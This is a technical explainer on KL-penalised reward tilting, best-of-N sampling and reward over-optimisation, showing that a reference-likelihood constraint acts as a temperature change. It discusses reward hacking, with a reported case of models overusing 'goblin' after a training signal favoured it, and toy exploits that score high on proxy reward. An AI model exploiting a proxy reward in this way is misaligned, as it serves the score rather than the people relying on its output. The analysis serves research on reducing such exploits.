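# Adding a reference-likelihood constraint to reward tilting: an effective temperature change

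## Reward tilting, the KL penalty and what reference likelihood measures

Reward tilting changes a probability distribution by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the exponential of its reward, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. It describes, in idealised form, the result of training a language model to score well on a reward while penalising drift from its starting point. A reference-likelihood constraint also requires the model's outputs to have a high average log-probability under the model as it was before this training.

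That earlier model is the reference model, p. It has learned to produce text, and usually to follow instructions, and it assigns a probability p(y) to every possible output y. (All of these distributions depend on the prompt, which the notation omits.) Developers want better outputs than p produces, but they can't pay people to grade millions of answers. Instead, they collect human comparisons between pairs of outputs and train a second network, a reward model, to predict which output people prefer. The reward model's score r(y) is the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality people actually want. It is expensive to measure, so experimenters substitute a much stronger reward model or a set of checked answers, which they call the gold reward.

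An exploit is an output that the proxy reward scores far above its true quality. A mild case comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and one reward signal in training encouraged its playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same problems without those words. The models learned to use them more often. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The post leaves open whether a learned reward model produced the signal, but any imperfect score can fail in this way.

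### The penalised objective and its solution

Maximising r alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring output, exploit or not. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model. For a trained model π, it is:

E_π[r(y)] − (1/λ) · KL(π‖p)

Here E_π is the average over outputs from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖p), is the average of log(π(y)/p(y)) over those same outputs; it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The number λ is the reward strength, and a large λ means a weak penalty. The best possible π is the tilted reference model, which for the moment can go by the name q:

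q(y) = p(y) · exp(λr(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(λr(y)) over all outputs. The proof takes two lines. Write out the divergence of any candidate π from q, substituting the formula for q:

KL(π‖q) = KL(π‖p) − λE_π[r] + log Z

Then divide by λ and rearrange:

E_π[r] − (1/λ) · KL(π‖p) = (1/λ) · log Z − (1/λ) · KL(π‖q)

The left side is the objective. On the right, only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = q. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives this identity, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) reaches the same solution with a Lagrange multiplier. Both derivations need Z to be finite, and any output with zero probability under p also has zero probability under q.

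To see what the tilt does, suppose the reference model finishes the sentence "The soup was" with "good" (probability 0.6), "salty" (0.3) or "transcendent" (0.1). Their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 2. Diners would rate them 1, 0 and 0, so "transcendent" is the exploit. At λ = 1 the tilt multiplies the three probabilities by e, 1 and e², and after rescaling they are 0.611, 0.112 and 0.277. At λ = 2 they are 0.435, 0.029 and 0.536.

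The average proxy reward keeps rising with λ, from 0.80 to 1.16 to 1.51. The average true reward, which is the probability of "good", rises from 0.600 to a peak of 0.634 near λ = 0.55, then falls to 0.435 by λ = 2. A weak tilt mostly takes probability from the bad word that the proxy scores correctly, and a strong one also takes it from "good".

### Best-of-N

For a real model, nobody can compute q directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that even sampling a single token from q would require summing over every possible continuation of the text. Reinforcement learning approximates q by adjusting the model's weights. Best-of-N needs no training. It draws N outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

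Best-of-N sampling also tilts p, but by rank, whereas q tilts it by raw score. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh draw from p scores no higher than y. For y to win, one of the N draws must be y and the other N − 1 must score no higher, which, ignoring ties, has probability N · p(y) · F(y)^(N−1). This is a tilt of p with log F(y) as the reward and N − 1 as the reward strength. The divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 8,192.

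Two small changes bring best-of-N closer to q. Soft best-of-N picks one of the N draws at random, with probability proportional to exp(λr), and approaches q as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues make the second change, drawing N from a Poisson distribution. If the proxy rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the resulting divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilt with the same average reward.

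### Over-optimisation

The rise and fall of true reward in the soup example is called reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard early measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, and optimised GPT-3 models against those proxies. The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, it followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants, so it peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its advance predictions up to N = 60,000.

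In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters, and it comes from one set-up with old models. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a likelihood term inside a penalty will separate exploits from good answers.

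*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how far a proxy can usefully be optimised, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and best-of-N with N up to 8,192. The highest gold reward reached grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise). This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles log M. Explicit tilting, approximated by reweighting the 8,192 samples for each prompt, gave the same scaling as best-of-N.

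The problem also occurs without a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from grading rubrics, a model's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model went from right to wrong on 141 of 320 held-out examples over the course of training, and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers also gained citations, legal phrasing and an average of 86 words.

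An imperfect proxy need not produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample. A proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every output the wrong score but does no harm, because it still ranks them all correctly. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, true reward either moves in one direction as optimisation increases or changes direction exactly once, and that change can also be from decline to improvement. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors fall on the outputs that optimisation favours.

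### Likelihood and spread

The surprisal of an output y is −log p(y), which measures in nats how improbable y is under the reference model. For the three words it is 0.51 ("good"), 1.20 ("salty") and 2.30 ("transcendent"). Surprisal adds up over the tokens of a text (the words or word fragments that a model handles one at a time), so it grows with length. Perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, removes this effect. For a one-token output it is 1/p(y), which is 1.67 for "good" and 10 for "transcendent".

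Taking logarithms in the formula for q shows that one extra nat of λr exactly cancels one extra nat of surprisal. "Transcendent" has 1.79 nats more surprisal than "good" and one more point of proxy reward, so it becomes more likely than "good" under q once λ passes 1.79.

Entropy, H, measures a distribution's spread as the average surprisal of its outputs under that same distribution. The reference model in the example has an entropy of 0.898 nats, and the maximum is 1.099, when all three words are equally likely. Temperature changes the spread without any reward. Applying temperature T means raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. T below 1 sharpens the distribution and T above 1 flattens it.

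There is only one way to apply a temperature to a single word, but there are two ways to apply it to longer text. The usual sampling setting applies it token by token, while a whole-output temperature applies to the probability of the complete text. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, note that only the whole-output temperature is guaranteed to preserve the order of complete texts by probability.

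The table applies these quantities to the soup example, in nats and with rounding. "Average surprisal" always means surprisal under the original p.

| Distribution | good | salty | transcendent | Average surprisal | Entropy | KL from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model p | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0 |
| p at temperature 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 | 0.685 | 0.594 | 0.091 |
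| p at temperature 2 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 | 1.088 | 1.038 | 0.050 |
| p tilted, λ = 1 | 0.611 | 0.112 | 0.277 | 1.085 | 0.902 | 0.182 |
| p tilted, λ = 2 | 0.435 | 0.029 | 0.536 | 1.491 | 0.800 | 0.691 |

In every row the last column is the average surprisal minus the entropy. This holds in general, because the logarithm of π(y)/p(y) splits into two pieces:

KL(π‖p) = −E_π[log p(y)] − H(π)

The first piece is the cross-entropy of π against p, which is the average surprisal under another name. Substituting the split into the penalised objective gives:

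E_π[r] + (1/λ) · E_π[log p(y)] + (1/λ) · H(π)

So the KL penalty does two jobs with one coefficient. It rewards outputs that the reference model finds likely, and it rewards spread.

Removing only the entropy term makes the best π put all its probability on the word with the highest r + (1/λ) · log p. As λ rises from 1 to 2, that word switches directly from "good" to "transcendent". If we remove only the likelihood term, the solution no longer depends on the reference model, and the probability of "transcendent" at λ = 1 rises from 0.277 to 0.665.

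A familiar fault in trained models is mode collapse, where a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers or styles when many would be acceptable. Slocum and colleagues asked a preference-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, and it kept giving the doctor the same name. To remedy this, they gave the two terms of the KL penalty separate coefficients.

Reference likelihood measures how typical an output is of the reference model, not how good it is. At temperature 0.5, the average surprisal falls from 0.898 to 0.685. Part of the fall comes from the exploit, whose probability drops from 0.100 to 0.022. But "salty" also becomes less likely, and the soup may really have been salty. The exploit is the least likely word here only by construction, and whether real exploits are unlikely under real reference models is an empirical question.

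Now suppose a developer also requires E_π[log p(y)] to stay above some floor. The KL penalty already contains this likelihood term, along with an entropy term. Reducing λ would pull the model back towards p by strengthening both terms together relative to the reward. The new requirement strengthens only the likelihood term, and changing its weight relative to entropy amounts to a change of temperature.

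## Why a likelihood constraint is a change of temperature

Suppose a developer wants a model's outputs to have an average proxy reward of at least a, and an average log-probability of at least b under the reference model. Many distributions may meet both demands. The developer picks the one that departs least from the reference model:

minimise KL(π‖p) subject to E_π[r(y)] ≥ a and E_π[log p(y)] ≥ b

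Both constraints apply to averages over all the model's outputs. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) sets up controlled text generation this way, and gives the example of requiring that 50% of a model's outputs mention a female character. No single output can meet or break that requirement. Similarly, a floor on average log-probability lets the model occasionally produce a very unlikely output, as long as the other outputs are likely enough to compensate.

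### The derivation

Assume that there are finitely many outputs and that p gives each of them a positive probability. Attach a multiplier λ to the reward floor, a multiplier γ to the likelihood floor, and a third, ν, to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. The Lagrangian is:

L = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/p(y)) − λ(Σ π(y)r(y) − a) − γ(Σ π(y) log p(y) − b) + ν(Σ π(y) − 1)

Differentiate with respect to the probability of a single output, π(y), and set the result to zero:

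log π(y) + 1 − log p(y) − λr(y) − γ log p(y) + ν = 0

Here log p(y) appears twice, once from the KL divergence and once from the new constraint. Collecting the two terms gives:

log π(y) = (1 + γ) log p(y) + λr(y) − (1 + ν)

Now take exponentials. The last term is the same for every output, so it only sets the normalising constant C:

π(y) = p(y)^(1+γ) · exp(λr(y)) / C

This is the tilted reference model of the previous section, except that p is raised to a reference exponent τ = 1 + γ. Raising p to the power τ is equivalent to setting its temperature to 1/τ, so the likelihood constraint acts as a temperature change to the reference model. *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning* (2022) gives the same derivation for any set of averages. It also checks that the second derivative, 1/π(y), is positive, so the solution is a minimum.

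With floors instead of exact targets, one more step is needed. Dymetman (2026) proves a useful identity in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Let π* be the solution above and π any other distribution. Then:

KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖π*) + KL(π*‖p) + λ(E_π[r] − E_π\*[r]) + γ(E_π[log p] − E_π\*[log p])

Suppose λ and γ are nonnegative and π* meets both floors, with equality for any floor whose multiplier is positive. Then the last two terms can't be negative for any π that also meets both floors. Since KL(π‖π*) is positive unless π = π*, every other such π has a higher divergence from p.

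There is also a shorter way to see why the answer is a temperature. Let p_τ be the reference model at temperature 1/τ, so p_τ(y) = p(y)^τ / C_τ. Writing out the definitions gives:

KL(π‖p) − γE_π[log p] = KL(π‖p_τ) − log C_τ

The last term does not depend on π, so adding the likelihood term to the ordinary KL penalty gives the same solution as leaving it out and measuring divergence from p_τ instead of p.

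Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) prove this equivalence as Corollary 1 of *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) instead start with a tempered reference model in the KL penalty and derive the same formula. In both papers, the temperature applies to the probability of the whole output, not to each token's distribution during sampling.

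### When the constraint binds

The rest of this section uses an example with four possible replies. The reference model gives a plain reply with probability 0.60, a good reply with probability 0.30, a fluent exploit with probability 0.099 and a garbled exploit with probability 0.001. Their log-probabilities are −0.51, −1.20, −2.31 and −6.91, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1, 3 and 6.

The plain tilt at λ = 1 has an average proxy reward of 2.42 and an average log-probability of −2.28. Suppose the developer requires that much reward and an average log-probability of at least −3. The plain tilt meets both requirements and has the lowest divergence of all distributions with that reward, so it is still the solution, and γ = 0. The same holds for any log-probability floor up to −2.28.

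A floor of −2.03 rules out the plain tilt. The solution then has γ = 1 and λ ≈ 1.845, and its average log-probability is exactly −2.03. Either the floor holds with equality or its multiplier is zero, a rule called complementary slackness. *Gibbs principle with infinitely many constraints* (2024) proves this rule in a much more general setting.

A floor can never produce a negative γ. If the developer raises the floor by a small amount δ, the lowest achievable divergence from p changes by about γδ. This change can't be negative, because raising the floor only removes distributions from consideration.

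An equality is different, because it can also force likelihood down. Suppose the developer keeps the reward at 2.42 and demands an average log-probability of exactly −2.47, which is below what the plain tilt delivers. Now γ = −0.5 and λ ≈ 0.504. The solution flattens the reference model, and the garbled exploit's probability rises from 11% under the plain tilt to 17%. At γ = −1 the reference exponent is zero and the reference model drops out of the formula altogether. Below that, as Wang and colleagues point out, the exponent inverts the reference model and favours its least likely outputs. (If outputs can be arbitrarily long, a flattened model may not even have a finite normalising constant. Sharpening does not cause this problem, since the sum of p(y)^τ is at most one when τ ≥ 1.)

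Some reward targets and likelihood floors can't be met together. The reference model has an average log-probability of −0.90, so a floor of −1.5 is easy to meet alone, and so is a reward of 2.42. But no distribution over the four replies achieves both. Any distribution is a mixture of the replies, so its average reward and average log-probability must lie in the convex hull of the four (reward, log-probability) points. At a reward of 2.42, the highest average log-probability in that hull is −1.96, below the floor of −1.5.

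Dymetman proves that any pair of targets strictly inside the shape has finite multipliers. Khalifa and colleagues say that on the edge, some outputs can lose all their probability, and tilted distributions with ever larger multipliers get arbitrarily close to the solution. At the edge point with reward 2.42, the mixture is 19% plain reply and 81% fluent exploit, and the good reply and the garbled exploit have zero probability.

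That is the limit γ → ∞ when the likelihood floor becomes ever stricter at a given reward. If λ stays fixed instead, the reward matters less and less as γ grows, and the distribution concentrates on the output most likely under p. In the example, that output is the plain reply, which has a proxy reward of zero.

With more than one prompt, the developer must also choose whether to apply the floor to the average over all prompts or to each prompt separately. Using the average gives a single γ, so all prompts share the same temperature. With separate floors, each prompt has its own γ, and prompts where the plain tilt already meets the floor keep the original temperature.

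### Finding the multipliers and sampling

The formula does not specify which λ and γ correspond to given values of a and b. Khalifa and colleagues estimate the multipliers for their constraints by sampling. Here, this means drawing a large batch of outputs from the reference model, weighting each one by exp(λr(y) + γ log p(y)), and adjusting the multipliers by gradient descent until the weighted averages match the targets. In their experiments, they stopped once the squared error was below 0.01.

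The weight contains γ rather than τ because the samples are drawn from p, which already supplies the first power of p. Wang and colleagues generate outputs using soft best-of-N with this weight in place of exp(λr). The divergence of the exact solution from the distribution this procedure samples from shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of candidates.

In practice a developer may skip the floors and set λ and γ directly. The objective is then:

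E_π[r] + (τ/λ) · E_π[log p(y)] + (1/λ) · H(π)

The weight on likelihood is now τ times the weight on entropy instead of equal to it, so the effective temperature 1/τ is the ratio of the entropy weight to the likelihood weight.

### Sharpening before or after the tilt

So far the order of operations has been to change the temperature of p and then tilt the result by the reward. The same distribution has another description:

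p(y)^τ · exp(λr(y)) = (p(y) · exp((λ/τ)r(y)))^τ

The right side applies a milder tilt to the original reference model, with reward strength λ/τ, and then sharpens the whole product, including the reward factor, by raising it to the power τ.

Raising probabilities to a positive power preserves their order, so the ranking of outputs by probability depends on λ and τ only through their ratio λ/τ. In the example, the plain tilt at λ = 1 makes the fluent exploit the most likely reply. With τ = 2 and λ still at 1, the outputs rank as they would under a plain tilt at λ = 0.5, and the plain reply comes first. With the constraint, one extra nat of surprisal cancels τ extra nats of λr instead of one.

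The effect of raising the exponent therefore depends on what stays fixed. In the example, doubling τ with λ held at 1 lowers the fluent exploit's probability from 52% to 25%, while doubling τ with λ/τ held at 1 raises it from 52% to 77%. The first change weakens the tilt relative to the reference model, and the second only sharpens the distribution. If τ keeps growing at a fixed λ/τ, all the probability ends up on the output with the highest log p + (λ/τ)r, which in this example is the fluent exploit.

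Wang and colleagues describe the same split as a pooling of opinions. Normalising exp(r) turns the reward model into a distribution, and the solution multiplies a power of p by a power of that distribution. Statisticians call this product a logarithmic opinion pool. They usually require the two powers to be non-negative and sum to one, so that only the relative weight of the two distributions can vary. Without that requirement, the overall sharpness can vary too.

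### Notation in the literature

The papers on this subject all use α and β, but with different meanings. Wang and colleagues maximise the average of βr + (α − 1) log p, minus the KL divergence. In Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues maximise the average reward plus α times the entropy, minus β times the cross-entropy. Mittal and colleagues use α for the power on the reference model and β for the coefficient on the KL penalty.

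| Quantity | Wang and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues | Mittal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | p^α · exp(βr) | p^(β/α) · exp(r/α) | p^α · exp(r/β) |
| Reference exponent, τ | α | β/α | α |
| Likelihood multiplier, γ | α − 1 | β/α − 1 | α − 1 |
| Reward strength, λ | β | 1/α | 1/β |
| Effective temperature, 1/τ | 1/α | α/β | 1/α |
| Strength of the milder tilt, λ/τ | β/α | 1/β | 1/(αβ) |
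| Plain KL-penalised case, τ = 1 | α = 1 | α = β | α = 1 |

Mittal and colleagues use τ for the temperature, whereas here it is the inverse temperature. Several intermediate lines of the proof in Slocum and colleagues' appendix have the wrong sign on the reference log-probability, but the final formula is right.

The λ/τ row matters most when comparing experiments. Slocum and colleagues held β at 0.1 and raised α from 0.1 to 1.1. This keeps λ/τ at 10 while τ falls from 1 to about 0.09, so it only flattens the ordinary KL-penalised solution. In Wang and colleagues' formula, varying α at a fixed β also changes the weight of the reward relative to the reference model.

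### Raising the floor at a fixed reward

The table follows the four replies through several settings. Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence are in nats, and all values are rounded.

| Setting | Plain | Good | Fluent exploit | Garbled exploit | Average proxy reward | Average surprisal | Entropy | KL from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model p | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
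| τ = 1, λ = 1 | 0.158 | 0.214 | 0.522 | 0.106 | 2.42 | 2.28 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| τ = 2, λ = 1 | 0.449 | 0.305 | 0.245 | 0.0005 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.07 | 0.10 |
| τ = 1, λ = 0.376 | 0.443 | 0.323 | 0.226 | 0.007 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| τ = 2, λ = 1.845 | 0.104 | 0.164 | 0.714 | 0.018 | 2.42 | 2.03 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| τ → ∞, reward held at 2.42 | 0.194 | 0 | 0.806 | 0 | 2.42 | 1.96 | 0.49 | 1.47 |

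Raising τ from 1 to 2 at λ = 1 cuts the combined share of the two exploits from 63% to 25% and raises the good reply's share from 21% to 31%. It also lowers the average proxy reward from 2.42 to 1.04. The developer could get the same average reward without a likelihood constraint by weakening the tilt to λ = 0.376, which would leave the exploits with 23% and the good reply with 32%. The constraint's distinct benefit is that it makes the garbled exploit about 14 times rarer than the weaker tilt does.

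Comparing settings with the same average proxy reward separates the effect of temperature from that of reward strength. At τ = 2, restoring the reward to 2.42 requires a λ of about 1.845. The garbled exploit still shrinks from 10.6% to 1.8%, but the fluent exploit grows from 52% to 71%, so the two together rise from 63% to 73%. The good reply falls from 21% to 16%.

The outputs are more likely under the reference model on average, as the constraint requires, but their distribution is further from the reference model's. Surprisal fell by 0.25 nats and entropy by 0.35, so the divergence, which is surprisal minus entropy, rose by 0.10. It had to rise because the plain tilt is the closest distribution to p with that reward.

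These movements follow a general pattern, which a short calculation gives. Let f be any quantity that depends on the output. As γ rises, and λ changes with it at some rate λ′, the average of f under π changes at the rate:

dE[f]/dγ = Cov(f, log p) + λ′ · Cov(f, r)

All covariances here are under the current π. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves the case without a separate reward, where only the first covariance appears.

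To hold the average proxy reward fixed, put f = r and set the rate to zero. This gives λ′ = −Cov(r, log p)/Var(r). In the example, high-reward replies tend to be unlikely ones, so the covariance is negative and λ has to rise along with γ. Substituting λ′ back in gives:

dE[f]/dγ = Cov(f, u), where u(y) = log p(y) − r(y) · Cov(r, log p)/Var(r)

The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of log p from r. So u is, up to a constant, the residual of that prediction: the part of an output's log-probability that its reward does not linearly explain. Its variance is:

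V = Var(log p) · (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation of r and log p under π. Putting f = log p shows that the average log-probability rises at rate V. For the entropy, take minus the average of log π:

H(π) = −(1 + γ)E[log p] − λE[r] + log C

When the multipliers γ and λ change, the change in log C cancels their direct effect on the entropy. Since E[r] stays constant, the entropy changes by −(1 + γ) times the change in E[log p], so it falls at rate (1 + γ)V. The KL divergence, which equals −E[log p] − H(π), rises at rate γV.

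At τ = 1 and λ = 1 in the example, Var(log p) is 3.01 and ρ is −0.938, so V is 0.36. Because γ is still zero, the KL divergence has an initial slope of zero. A small gain in average log-probability therefore barely raises the divergence, but it lowers entropy by as many nats as it adds to the average. At γ = 1, where λ is 1.845, V has fallen to 0.12. At the marginal rates there, raising average log-probability by one more nat would lower entropy by two nats and raise the divergence by one.

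If r and log p are perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, V is zero, and changing the temperature at a fixed reward does nothing. In the extreme case, the reward equals log p. Tomihari and Sato show that KL-penalised training on this reward yields a power of the reference model, with exponent 1 + λ in the present notation. Adding a likelihood constraint would raise the exponent to 1 + λ + γ, so only the sum λ + γ would matter. *On the existence and characterization of the maxent distribution* states more generally that multipliers need not be unique when the constrained quantities are linearly dependent.

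For exploits, let S be any set of outputs and let f be 1 for members of S and 0 otherwise. Its average is the probability of S, and the formula becomes:

dπ(S)/dγ = Cov(1_S, u) = π(S) · (average residual of the outputs in S)

At a fixed reward, a stricter likelihood floor reduces the probability of exploits only if they are, on average, less likely under p than the straight-line prediction from their rewards. Exploits can be less likely than ordinary outputs and still not meet this condition.

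In the example at τ = 1 and λ = 1, the garbled exploit's log-probability is 1.20 nats below the line's prediction and the fluent exploit's is 0.52 nats above it. Multiplying these residuals by the exploits' probabilities gives the initial rates of change in probability, −0.127 and +0.274 per unit of γ, so the exploits' combined probability rises at first. The plain reply is the most likely of the four under p, but it loses probability at first because its log-probability is 0.55 nats below what the line predicts for a reward of zero. The good reply, with a residual of −0.28, also loses probability at first.

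The rates hold only locally, because the line shifts as π changes. The plain reply falls to 10% at τ = 2 but ends at 19% in the limit, where its lower reward offsets the fluent exploit's reward of 3 and keeps the average at 2.42. With different numbers, the exploits' total probability could fall. For example, if the garbled reply were the only exploit, its negative residual would make the total fall from the start.

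## Variants of the constraint that are not a plain change of temperature

The temperature result depends on the developer bounding the average log-probability of complete outputs, as we have assumed so far. But "perplexity constraint" and "typicality constraint" can also refer to bounds that reshape the reference model in other ways.

Most of these variants need only a small change to the derivation. Suppose the developer requires the average of some quantity f(y) to be at least b, with multiplier γ. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero now gives:

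π(y) = p(y) · exp(λr(y)) · exp(γf(y)) / C

When f = log p, the extra factor is p(y)^γ, which raises the exponent on p to 1 + γ. If f is not a multiple of log p plus a constant, the extra factor is generally not a power of p, so the solution is not a change of temperature.

### Bounds per output and bounds per token

Because surprisal adds up over tokens, a bound on the log-probability of the whole output also favors shorter outputs. Suppose half of the reference model's outputs have 100 tokens and half have 200, and every output has a surprisal of 1 nat per token. With no reward and γ = 0.1, the factor p^γ multiplies the probability of each short output by e^−10 and of each long output by e^−20. After rescaling, short outputs are about 22,000 times as common as long ones, although the exponent rises only from 1 to 1.1.

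Real models show the same link between length and likelihood. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 responses of up to 256 tokens per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The correlation between a response's length and its probability under the model was −0.877 on general instructions, −0.924 on prompts testing harmlessness and −0.854 on those testing helpfulness. This led them to try a form of best-of-N that adjusts for length instead of likelihood.

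The obvious repair is to divide by the number of tokens, |y|, and bound the average of log p(y)/|y|. The solution becomes:

π(y) = p(y)^(1 + γ/|y|) · exp(λr(y)) / C

The exponent now depends on the output's length. At γ = 100, it is 11 for a 10-token output, 2 for a 100-token output and 1.1 for a 1,000-token output. Outputs of the same length have the same temperature, but the constraint sharpens the distribution over short outputs much more than over long ones. In the example with two lengths, every output has the same surprisal per token, so the extra factor is the same for all of them and both lengths stay equally common.

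The two bounds can also favour different outputs. Given a 10-token answer at 2 nats per token and a 40-token answer at 1 nat per token, the whole-output bound favours the short answer by 20γ nats, while the per-token bound favours the long one by γ nats.

Wang and colleagues used token-averaged log-likelihoods for this reason in an experiment on grade-school maths problems. They drew candidate answers from a reference model and chose among them using calibrated weights on the scores of four language models. A weight of ω on the reference model's own score gives p an exponent of 1 + (ω − 1)/|y| for an answer of |y| tokens. Phi-3.5-mini's calibrated weight as the reference model was 8.82. As an exponent on whole outputs, 8.82 would sharpen p drastically, but for a 200-token answer the exponent is only 1.04. A weight from one kind of bound, token-averaged or whole-output, therefore can't be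 read as an inverse temperature in the other.

A third possibility is to cap the perplexity of a whole batch, which divides the total surprisal by the total number of tokens. If the cap allows h nats per token, the requirement is that the average of log p(y) + h|y| is at least zero. The solution is:

π(y) = p(y)^(1+γ) · exp(γh|y|) · exp(λr(y)) / C

This is the ordinary temperature change plus a bonus of γh nats per token. If an output has a surprisal of h nats per token, the bonus exactly offsets the extra sharpening, whatever the output's length.

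### A floor on every output

A floor on the average log-probability still allows some very unlikely outputs. In the previous section's four-reply example, a mixture of 77% plain replies and 23% garbled exploits has an average of about −1.98, so it meets the floor of −2.03 used there.

To rule this out, the developer can require log p(y) ≥ c for every output that the model can produce. Any output below the floor must then have zero probability. Among the remaining outputs, the minimisation is the original one without a likelihood term, so the solution is:

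π(y) = p(y) · exp(λr(y)) / C if log p(y) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

This variant truncates the reference model without sharpening it. At a given λ, the odds between any two remaining outputs are the same as under the plain tilt. With c = −3 and λ = 1, only the garbled exploit is removed. The fluent exploit rises from 52% to 58% and the good reply from 21% to 24%, so the odds between them stay at about 2.4 to 1.

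The average proxy reward falls from 2.42 to 1.99. Restoring it takes a λ of about 1.32, which raises the fluent exploit's probability to 75%. With the average floor of −2.03, the two exploits together had a probability of 73% at the same reward. The hard floor eliminates the garbled exploit completely, but it treats all outputs above the floor alike, and the stronger tilt needed to restore the reward makes the fluent exploit more likely.

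Text generators already truncate the distribution over each next token. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) describes the common methods in one formula: keep a subset of the possible next tokens, set the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescale. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a chosen share. A hard floor truncates the distribution over complete outputs, where length again matters. In the example with two lengths, a floor of −150 nats would remove every 200-token output.

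### The typical set and two-sided bands

Under all of these bounds, more likely outputs count as better. A typicality constraint also excludes outputs that are too likely. Meister and colleagues use a biased coin to illustrate the reason, which comes from information theory.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and someone flips it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, with a surprisal of 51.1 nats. A particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a surprisal of 67.3 nats, so it is about 11 million times less likely. But there are about 1.4 × 10^28 sequences with exactly 60 heads, and together they have a probability of about 8%. The all-heads sequence has a probability of about 7 × 10^−23, so anyone who saw it would doubt that the coin's probability of heads was really 0.6.

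The typical set contains the sequences whose surprisal per symbol is close to the entropy per symbol, which is 0.673 nats for this coin. If "close" means within 0.05 nats, the set consists of all sequences with 48 to 72 heads, which have a total probability of about 99%. The all-heads sequence is well outside the set because its surprisal is 0.511 nats per flip. As sequences get longer, the typical set has nearly all of the probability for any fixed margin, while the most likely sequence usually stays outside it.

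The effect of a two-sided constraint, which keeps the reference log-probability within a band, depends on how the developer imposes it. If the band applies to the average log-probability, the result is still a plain change of temperature. Only one edge can bind at a time, and the exponent on the reference model is above 1 when the lower edge binds and below 1 when the upper edge does. If the band applies to every output, the constraint truncates the tilted reference model at both ends.

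The developer can also limit the average distance of each output's surprisal from a target h. With s(y) = −log p(y), the quantity f is −|s(y) − h|, and the solution is:

π(y) = p(y) · exp(λr(y)) · exp(−γ|s(y) − h|) / C

For outputs less likely than the target, the last factor is proportional to p^γ, so the exponent on p is 1 + γ and the constraint sharpens the distribution. For outputs more likely than the target, the factor is proportional to p^−γ, so the exponent is 1 − γ, which flattens the distribution and, when γ > 1, reverses the order of these outputs.

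In the four-reply example, with the reference model's entropy of 0.90 as the target and λ = γ = 1, the plain reply gets 27%, the good reply 40%, the fluent exploit 32% and the garbled exploit 0.07%. The one-sided constraint with the same λ and γ gave them 45%, 31%, 25% and 0.05%. Penalising excess likelihood moves probability from the plain reply to both the good reply and the fluent exploit.

Long samples from p almost always fall in its typical set, so a band around the reference model's entropy changes little until the reward tilt pushes outputs out of it. Meister and colleagues add that the theory assumes a process that keeps running with stable statistics, whereas a language model's text ends. They also note that plain sampling often produces incoherent text because the model only approximates human language.

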